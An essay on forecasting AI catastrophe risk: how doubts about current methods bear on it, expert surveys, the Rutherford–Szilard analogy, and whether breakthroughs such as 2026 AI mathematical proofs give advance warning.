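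Suppose that a critique, if sound, implies only a 1 percent chance that current methods will produce superhuman AI within 25 years. A reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the critique is unsound, and would estimate P(C) at 40 percent if it were. The reader's overall P(C) should then be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40%, or 8.8 percent, nearly nine times what the critique implies. If a milder critique implied 10 percent, the same doubts would give 16 percent, only 1.6 times what it implies. The paper notes that very low estimates are the most sensitive to this correction, and that very high ones are just as sensitive in the other direction. Someone who is 99 percent sure that current methods will succeed, or that superhuman AI would kill everyone, should lower that estimate for the same reason.

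The effect of this correction on the total risk again depends on the hazard rate. At 2 percent a year, raising P(C) from 1 percent to 8.8 percent raises the total only from 4.0 percent to 4.5 percent, because most of the danger comes from a new method. At 0.1 percent a year, the same change raises the total from about 0.3 percent to 1.1 percent. A mistake about current methods therefore matters most to the estimates of skeptics who also think a breakthrough very unlikely.

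A skeptic can reduce this doubt by offering several independent arguments. Giddings and Mangano did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any which did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge and so be detectable elsewhere in nature, and that stable neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If three fully independent arguments each have a 20 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that all three are unsound is less than 1 percent. But arguments against neural networks often share an assumption, such as that learning from examples can never produce real understanding, and if that assumption is false, they all fail.

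Some readers worried that Ord and colleagues' reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Whether this answer applies to AI depends on whether Russell and Byrnes have described a plausible mechanism. The mechanism they describe is at least detailed enough for others to criticize.

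### How far the estimate should fall

The same averaging applies to the hazard rate, the least certain number in the formula. Suppose a person is 80 percent confident that the rate is 0.1 percent a year and gives the other 20 percent to a rate of 2 percent. They should average the values of P(B) that the two rates imply, rather than use only the lower rate. The average is about 10 percent over 25 years, four times what the lower rate implies, and most of it comes from the higher rate, even though this person thinks that rate is less likely.

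With that P(B), a conditional risk of 10 percent on both routes and a P(C) of 50 percent, the total risk is 5.5 percent. Suppose this person then reads a critique that would put P(C) at 2 percent if sound, but gives it a 20 percent chance of being unsound, in which case P(C) stays at 50 percent. The new P(C) is about 12 percent, and the total risk falls by more than 60 percent, to 2.0 percent. Russell is therefore wrong if he means that doubts about current methods should bring no comfort. They should considerably reassure anyone who thinks breakthroughs are rare and has no particular reason to fear the next method more than this one, though they may not reassure someone who agrees with Byrnes about the next method.

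Doubt about current methods can lower the total risk in this example only to about 1 percent, even if it brings P(C) to zero. Going lower requires a smaller chance of a breakthrough or a safer new method. Suppose someone is certain that current methods will fail and puts the conditional risk at 10 percent. Assuming a constant yearly chance of a breakthrough, that chance must be below about 0.4 percent to keep the 25-year risk under 1 percent. Large jumps in AI Impacts' trends were rarer than that, and solutions to mathematical conjectures were more common, so the historical counts do not show whether the yearly chance for AI is above or below 0.4 percent.

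## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Both sides of the dispute also appeal to what AI researchers think, because history does not show how likely a breakthrough in AI is in any given year. In surveys, most researchers doubt that scaling up current methods will lead to human-level AI, yet the typical researcher also puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent or more. These answers fit Russell's position if largely the same researchers gave both, but hardly anyone has checked whether they did.

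### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, set out to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience. Bostrom had drawn on surveys of experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe one from 2012 and 2013, in which they asked four groups when machines would reach a high level of intelligence and what risks would follow. Etzioni put a single question to fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are senior researchers elected by the association. He asked when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them replied, a response rate of 41 percent:

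| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded in MIT Technology Review that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

Russell was one of the 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years." In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Bostrom had asked about one when he surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom thought the dates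 in his surveys were too early, and that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change.

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive don't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Russell was not the only person who expected human-level AI to arrive late and was still concerned about it. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted a later arrival than most AI scientists did, but argued that safety research should start anyway because it would take several decades.

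Near the end, Dafoe and Russell used the story of Rutherford and Szilard to warn against claiming that a powerful technology "will never come to fruition". Only 20 of the 80 fellows had claimed that. The story counts more against Etzioni's own phrase, since calling something beyond the horizon suggests that people will see it coming. But the main objection to his article is that he drew a conclusion about danger from a question about dates, and that objection doesn't depend on the story.

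Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that scientists should assess claims about risk using data, that his article had offered unique data, and that "time will tell" on the remaining differences. He did not mention Rutherford or address the complaint that his question was about something else.

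### Doubts about scaling

By 2025 Etzioni and Russell were both on a panel of 24 researchers that AAAI had convened to study the future of the field. So was Rodney Brooks, whose talk of centuries Russell had answered in 2014. For the panel's report, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

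Seventy-six percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fortune (2025) reported the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that larger language models alone would not reach human level.

This is the best evidence that paradigm skepticism was the majority view among researchers, but it has weaknesses. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent answered the ones on reasoning and 31 percent the ones on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76 percent may be a share of a smaller, self-selected group. The survey took place before spring 2025. AI models have since solved research-level mathematics problems, so some respondents would probably answer differently now.

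Researchers can also doubt that scaling will be enough without thinking that AI must wait for an unknown idea. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* took this as the main result. Symbolic AI is older than today's neural networks. If what is missing is a good way to combine the two, the situation is less like 1933 than 1940, when Fermi and Szilard had uranium and graphite and needed to arrange them. But some of the gaps have no known remedy. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events and causal reasoning.

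AAAI did not ask respondents to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The closest question was about priorities. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77 percent of respondents said they would put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. This shows that the doubters were not indifferent to risk, but a person could give the same answer about a technology with only ordinary risks.

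### Estimates of catastrophe

The most widely quoted catastrophe estimate comes from a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran in late 2023. She and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. In one version of the main question, they asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who answered this version. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures.

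Critics have suggested that worried people were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject also had a median of 5 percent. The medians were 5 or 10 percent across three versions of the question. Grace does not claim that these are reliable forecasts, but she thinks they are useful because they show that some people who work in AI are worried, when people often assumed that none were. The survey refutes Etzioni's headline on that narrow point.

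The survey is now dated, since researchers answered it within a year of ChatGPT's release. Grace ran another in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses the 2023 figures as its human benchmark. It reports the results of putting the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models were trained on human writing, so their answers are not an independent check on what people think.

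More recent figures vary widely with who is answering. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a median of about 50 percent on a question adapted from Grace's. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a conference for people who work on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. All three groups consisted largely of people who had sought out the subject, so they are poor guides to opinion among AI researchers as a whole.

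Wording can matter even more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5 percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People who are not used to small probabilities may write "5 percent" when they only mean "unlikely". AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, but the difference between a 5 percent median and a 2 percent one still doesn't deserve much weight.

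Researchers also use the word "catastrophe" for very different events. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing one within five years. Other researchers reserve the word for the death of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people.

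### What a slow decade would change

The best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began with 339 experts and which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since the summer of 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median from this panel is therefore the middle of a very wide range.

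In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people then alive died within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

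| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Paradigm skeptics generally expect something like the slow scenario, so the table gives a rough idea of how much the risk would fall if they were right. The experts put the risk this century at 2 percent in that scenario, a fifth of their estimate for rapid progress. That is still a lot for an event on this scale, and nearly all of the risk comes after 2030. The experts evidently think a disappointing decade would leave plenty of time for AI to become dangerous later, whether through a new idea or through slow improvement of old ones.

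If these were the only two scenarios, the panel's answers would imply a 6.0 percent risk by 2100 for someone who thought them equally likely. Lowering the chance of rapid progress to 10 percent would cut the estimate to 2.8 percent, a fall of just over half. That is between the two results of the earlier calculation with two routes to superhuman AI, where a similar change of mind lowered the risk by a third when breakthroughs were common and by more than three-quarters when they were rare.

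The comparison is inexact because progress could be slow even if current methods had no inherent limit, for example if governments restricted AI or investors lost patience. A skeptic might also expect a breakthrough before 2030. The same experts answered for both scenarios, so the table shows how they think risk depends on progress, but not whether the skeptics among them worry less than the others.

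The panel has also indirectly estimated how soon a breakthrough might come. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that does at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job better than a highly skilled professional, for no more than five times the cost. If it does arrive, the median date is 2050, 24 years away and just inside Etzioni's horizon.

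Suppose that current methods have a 20 percent chance of producing AGI by 2100, which is roughly what the AAAI survey suggests. For the total chance of AGI by then to reach 80 percent, a new method would need a 75 percent chance of arriving if current ones failed, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. Over 74 years, that is a hazard rate of about 1.9 percent a year. This is three times the rate at which mathematicians have settled conjectures, and far above the roughly 0.4 percent at which doubts about current methods become very reassuring. The figure combines answers from two different groups of people, and AGI in this sense falls short of superhuman AI. Researchers may also be too optimistic about their own field. Still, experts who take part in such surveys generally expect the missing pieces to be found, which makes the AAAI result a weaker reason for calm.

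### Do the doubters worry less?

Researchers who doubt that current methods will lead to human-level AI differ widely on the risk of catastrophe. LeCun and Russell both think larger language models will not be enough, but LeCun has put the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent, while Russell has compared AI development to Russian roulette. Finding out which view is typical of these skeptics would require asking the same people about both current methods and catastrophe.

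*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to measuring how many researchers share Russell's combination of views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Only 27 percent agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms could produce AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Yet 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Russell's combination was therefore common among respondents, since at least half thought researchers should be concerned but did not agree that existing methods were enough.

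The statement that researchers "should be concerned" is a weak one, though. In the same survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, the view that the Rutherford–Szilard argument is meant to answer.

Field also reported average agreement by occupation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

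| Group | Existing paradigms can produce AGI | Catastrophic risks are overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Academics | 2.40 | 3.27 |
| Industry | 2.29 | 3.57 |

Across the three groups, the more faith a group had in existing methods, the more worried it was. This is some evidence that researchers who doubt those methods worry less. But there were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field belonged to, and the other two groups barely differed. The belief about existing methods was also not among those that Field found to be most strongly correlated with one another. Attitudes to risk were correlated with answers to other questions, such as whether future AI would have goals of its own and whether people could simply switch it off.

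Field also gave each participant one of four readings, including an excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine", the 2014 reply in which Russell told Szilard's story. Readers rated the excerpt the most convincing of the four, but none of the readings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Field describes the excerpt as a summary of Russell's fears about misaligned AI, so it may not have mentioned Rutherford.

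In the February 2026 conference poll, attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk. The correlation between expected date and estimated risk was −0.25, which means that differences in expected dates account for only about 6 percent of the variation in the risk estimates. The attendees had already decided that existential risk deserved their time, so the link may be stronger among researchers in general.

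### Skeptics who expected powerful AI

An older study gives a reason why the link might be weak. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued and tried to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median skeptic's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

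The two groups gave similar odds that powerful AI would be built by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of AI that outperformed people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains at 90 percent, and the concerned group put it at 88 percent. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's median risk of catastrophe by its median chance of such AI gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13 percent for the skeptics and 23 percent for the concerned group. The groups therefore disagreed almost entirely about what would happen after the technology arrived. Citing Szilard to persuade these skeptics that powerful AI might be built would have been pointless, since they already expected it.

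The Rutherford–Szilard story is more relevant to the skeptics' tendency to assume that the world usually changes slowly. What happened between 1933 and 1945 is a good counterexample, though only one. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, they gave a median date of 2450, while the concerned group gave 2045. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the skeptics giving a 30 percent chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI and the concerned group 40 percent.

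Some of the skeptics did not think their low estimates were a reason to relax. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate on 38 questions from an earlier study, so neither group could point to a better record. The 2023 project, a version of which appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed. It can show that people may dismiss the danger without doubting the technology, but not how many researchers do.

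### A survey that would answer the question

No published survey seems to have compared the catastrophe estimates of people who doubt current methods with those of people who do not. It would not be hard to do. Researchers would need to ask each respondent for five probabilities:

1. Current methods produce superhuman AI by 2050.
2. A new method does so by 2050, if current ones fail.
3. Catastrophe follows, if current methods succeed.
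4. Catastrophe follows, if a new method succeeds.
5. AI causes a catastrophe by either route.

The first four answers imply a value for the fifth. For example, somebody who answered 10, 40, 10 and 10 percent should put the total at 4.6 percent. If the same person wrote 0.5 percent, they would be more reassured by their doubts about current methods than their own beliefs justify. The second and fourth answers would also show whether people who doubt current methods think a breakthrough is unlikely, or likely but harmless.

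Comparing doubters with believers would not show whether opinions about scaling influence opinions about catastrophe, because a researcher who dislikes speculation may reject both. The surveyors could instead show a random half of the respondents a strong critique of current methods, then ask everyone for the five probabilities. If the critique lowered the first probability but barely changed the last, that would be good evidence that experts reason as Russell does. The surveyors should also let some respondents answer in odds, since switching from percentages changed the answers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute could run this study on its existing panel.

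### A poll in 1933

Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure only what researchers believe. If someone had adapted AAAI's question for nuclear physicists in September 1933 and asked whether scaling up current approaches was likely to yield atomic power, most would probably have agreed with Rutherford and answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They would have been right about proton bombardment, but their answers would not have helped anyone predict fission.

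Asking more physicists in 1933 would not have helped, because nobody yet knew that a neutron could split uranium, not even those who expected atomic power anyway. Averaging many opinions reduces errors that differ from person to person. If 100 forecasters make independent errors of about the same size, the error in their average is typically a tenth as large. But averaging does not remove an error that all 100 share because they are missing the same fact.

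Shared ignorance can just as easily make experts too hopeful. If polled, many of the delegates in Geneva in 1955 might have accepted Homi Bhabha's forecast of controlled fusion within two decades, because they did not yet know how hard it would be to confine a hot gas. AI researchers may overestimate or underestimate what AI still lacks, and the 76 percent who doubt scaling may be right without knowing how close the alternative is.

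## Whether an AI breakthrough would be visible in advance

People who doubt current methods often reply to the Rutherford–Szilard argument that they would see an alternative coming, so they do not need to know how close it is. They say that nothing in sight resembles the missing idea, and that once something does, there will be time to act.

The events of the 1930s support the critics' reply. News of fission reached the leading physicists within weeks, almost four years before the first reactor and more than six before the first bomb. A government that ignored Szilard in 1933, waited for somebody to find a reaction that released neutrons and then acted at once would have lost little. New ideas also take time to become working machines, and the first versions usually work badly. AI researchers publish, change employers and compete for attention, so a promising prototype would be hard to hide.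 The critics can therefore accept that somebody may have the missing idea tomorrow, as long as the new method is visible for long enough while it is still too weak to be dangerous.

### What Brooks and LeCun think is missing

Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 2014 of a timescale of centuries, thinks people read too much into demonstrations. In a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, he pointed out that a person who can label a photograph as people playing frisbee also knows what shape a frisbee is and whether anyone can eat one. A program that produced the same label lacked this knowledge, but people who saw the label assumed the program had it. Brooks added that robots and AI take far longer to come into wide use than their builders expect. He also distrusted arguments about machines of unlimited power, because nobody can refute them.

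The frisbee example is out of date, since any current chatbot can answer those questions. Brooks's general warning still holds, because a machine that does one thing well may do a related thing badly. But the slow spread of robots through factories is poor evidence about how soon someone will find a better way for machines to learn.

Yann LeCun's position fits the reply less well than it first appears. In late 2025 he acted on his doubts about language models and left Meta to found a company that builds world models, systems that learn to predict how a physical situation will develop. He therefore believes he already knows roughly what is missing. If he is right, a breakthrough is in sight, and his calm about catastrophe must rest on how he expects such machines to behave.

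### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, whose 2016 poll put superintelligence beyond the horizon, gave the reply its most testable form. He did so in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints with objections between the paragraphs. Miners used to carry canaries because bad air overcame the birds before it harmed people. Etzioni proposed four advances that would give a similar warning about AI:

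1. A program formulates its own learning problems, as a teenager does who wants to drive and decides to practice parallel parking.
2. Self-driving cars drive as well as people.
3. An AI doctor can interview patients, consult colleagues and handle complications.
4. A machine passes a limited version of the Turing test, for example by holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

Etzioni left out games because he credited AlphaGo's victory to the people who had framed the problem. To show how far off the fourth advance was, he told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa could not answer. Sentences like this, known as Winograd schemas, test whether a machine can work out what "it" refers to. Etzioni wrote that when a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and to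 decide what AI must never do.

*Response to Oren Etzioni* disputes this last step. Etzioni had introduced the canaries as signs that superintelligence was "around the corner", so his promise of ample time holds only if such a machine can be made safe quickly, and he gave no reason to think it can. The reply, written as COVID-19 was beginning to spread, compares his policy to cutting the budget for epidemic control until a local outbreak appears.

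*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post from the week his article appeared, makes a point in his favor. Nobody could put self-driving cars and AI doctors into everyday use without first solving limited versions of the safety problem, so reaching those milestones would produce some safety knowledge. The post notes that whether this knowledge would carry over to superhuman AI is a separate question.

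Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more careful method, in which experts together draw a graph of how capabilities depend on one another and use it to choose which milestones to watch. But the graph can include only milestones that the experts can name. If nuclear physicists had drawn such a graph in 1933, it would have included better accelerators but not fission.

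### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the best-known argument against waiting for a sign, predates Etzioni's list. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke. Among students who were alone, 75 percent reported it, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

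Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the book behind the *If Anyone Builds It* website, argued that AI would produce warning signs, like smoke under a door, but never a fire alarm. Smoke is better evidence of fire, since most alarms are false, but an alarm lets everyone leave without looking foolish because each person knows that the others have heard it too. With AI, he argued, people would be able to dispute every sign until the machine itself was running.

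Yudkowsky's main reason for doubting that a breakthrough would be visible in advance is that researchers who cannot see how to build something feel much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. He cites Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away and Fermi's doubts about a chain reaction. Some of his history is loose. He says Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but Fermi called it a remote possibility and put the chance at 10 percent. He also says Rutherford dismissed energy from fission, which nobody had yet discovered. The argument does not depend on these details. Yudkowsky also points out that the people who know most determine when a technology arrives, so a typical researcher's sense of difficulty is a poor guide. Tools improve as well. He estimated that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week what the whole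 field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel, whose members mostly agreed that human-level AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no robot would empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said that no program would score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, where the best result was then between 50 and 60 percent. Within months, a program had reached about 70 percent. Yudkowsky concluded that people who hesitate to predict what AI will be unable to do in two years should not be confident about what it will be unable to do in ten.

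That conclusion is too strong. Someone can be sure that nobody will land on Mars next year without being able to name the least impressive space feat that nobody will achieve. It is harder to identify the exact limit of what is possible than to recognize that something is well beyond it. His thesis is also difficult to refute. If a sign persuaded everyone, he could say it had come too close to the end to count. He allows for this when he writes that the signs might become blatant "very soon before the end".

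### When an absence of signs is evidence

Etzioni and Yudkowsky disagree about two probabilities. Let B be a breakthrough within the next ten years, and let N be the fact that nobody can see a sign of it today. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a breakthrough change as follows:

P(B | N) / P(not B | N) = [P(B) / P(not B)] × [P(N | B) / P(N | not B)]

Silence lowers the odds only if it is less likely when a breakthrough is coming than when it is not. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent chance of a breakthrough within ten years and then sees no sign of one. These inputs are illustrative:

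| Chance of a visible sign if a breakthrough is coming | Chance of a similar sign if it is not | Chance of a breakthrough after seeing no sign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 12% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% |

Etzioni's reassurance holds only if something like the top row is true, while Yudkowsky defends the bottom row. The bottom row was about right for atomic power in 1933, because the physicists in a position to notice a sign did not know what to look for.

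How early a sign appears matters as much as how reliable it is. Suppose a breakthrough has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, and a clear sign always comes ten years ahead. If there is no sign today, there will be no breakthrough in the next ten years, but the chance of one within 25 years falls only from 40 percent to 26 percent. Whether this is reassuring depends on how long preparation takes. People can wait for the sign if making superhuman AI safe takes five years, but not if it takes twenty, because work that began at the sign would finish ten years after the breakthrough.

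### Simon, Minsky and chess

AI's history contains both false alarms and surprises. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His most quoted forecast, usually dated to 1965, is that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early forecasts, dates it to 1960 and notes that Simon added that people would keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to him a forecast of human-level AI in three to eight years, but he denied making it.

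These researchers did have signs to go on, since their programs could already play games and handle some mathematics. Many of them also believed that great chess drew on the core of human intelligence, so they in effect treated success at chess as an early sign of human-level AI. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but human-level AI did not follow. As Yudkowsky observes, people mainly learned that a machine could play chess without techniques that worked for much else. False signs have been common in AI, so any single sign is weaker evidence.

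Overoptimism about AI was less widespread among early researchers than people now remember. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years and another 32 percent expected it within 20 to 50. The remaining 42 percent put it more than 50 years away, and they were right. By 1977 John McCarthy, who had organized early work at Stanford, thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and put the wait at between five and 500 years, a range too wide to support either optimism or complacency.

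### Go and language

AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, though some experts had expected that to take most of the century. Anyone who followed the research closely had about a year's notice, because by late 2014 researchers had trained neural networks to predict strong players' moves. AlphaGo combined such networks with two other existing methods, reinforcement learning and a search through possible moves.

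Etzioni and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions from AlphaGo. Etzioni thought it showed how much human labor each narrow success required. Yudkowsky thought its methods were more general than Deep Blue's and that general learning was easier than he had believed. Their disagreement is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that people can always dispute the warning signs, although the later success of similar methods suggests that his interpretation of AlphaGo was better.

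Language was a bigger surprise. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the journalist Robert Wright writes that people once expected to have to build the connection between words and meanings into a machine deliberately. By 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was telling an audience that systems worked much better with no built-in knowledge of language. Etzioni missed a sign of this progress because he questioned Alexa, a consumer product, when he could have tested a research model. According to a comment on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, OpenAI's GPT-2 had by then raised the best score by a language model on Winograd schemas from 63 to 71 percent, compared with about 92 for people.

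Language models are also the closest thing in recent AI to Szilard's kind of surprise. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text and would soon change the whole field. Yudkowsky's essay, published later that year, discusses AlphaGo at length but does not mention the transformer, although he was one of the people most worried about such ideas. Even so, the transformer was an improved kind of neural network, and most of what followed came from making it larger.

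Progress sped up again in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index of the best models' abilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This partly supports the paradigm skeptics, since enlarging language models was not enough by itself. But reinforcement learning is decades old, and companies added it to their existing networks.

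### The mathematics of 2026

Hardly anyone foresaw what AI did in mathematics in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations that describe the flow of fluids. The researchers' estimate of the wait was about 17 times too long, an error between Fermi's and Wilbur Wright's in size.

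Todd, a writer on AI, had himself given the event a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current methods, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

There were warnings, but they left little time to react. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, someone using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Even specialists underestimated how fast such results would come. In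 Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls that in January he had expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, to take 10 to 20 years, but by his count it took seven months.

News of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread, came with even less notice. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts being asked at a dinner on 19 November whether such a proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things, since AI had already proved a weaker version. The next morning he woke to the news that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of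 the hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code.

Some of the mathematics was new, such as the "completely new bizarre code" behind a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In other cases, people had already done groundwork. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours before OpenAI's announcement about fluids, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted progress he had made with Alpöge, building on a program that two other mathematicians had started.

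The machines behind these proofs, by contrast, seem to be the product of existing methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. Companies keep many details of their training secret, so an unpublished idea may have mattered more than outsiders know. Judging by what they have published, though, the machines required neither a new paradigm nor anything like the discovery of fission.

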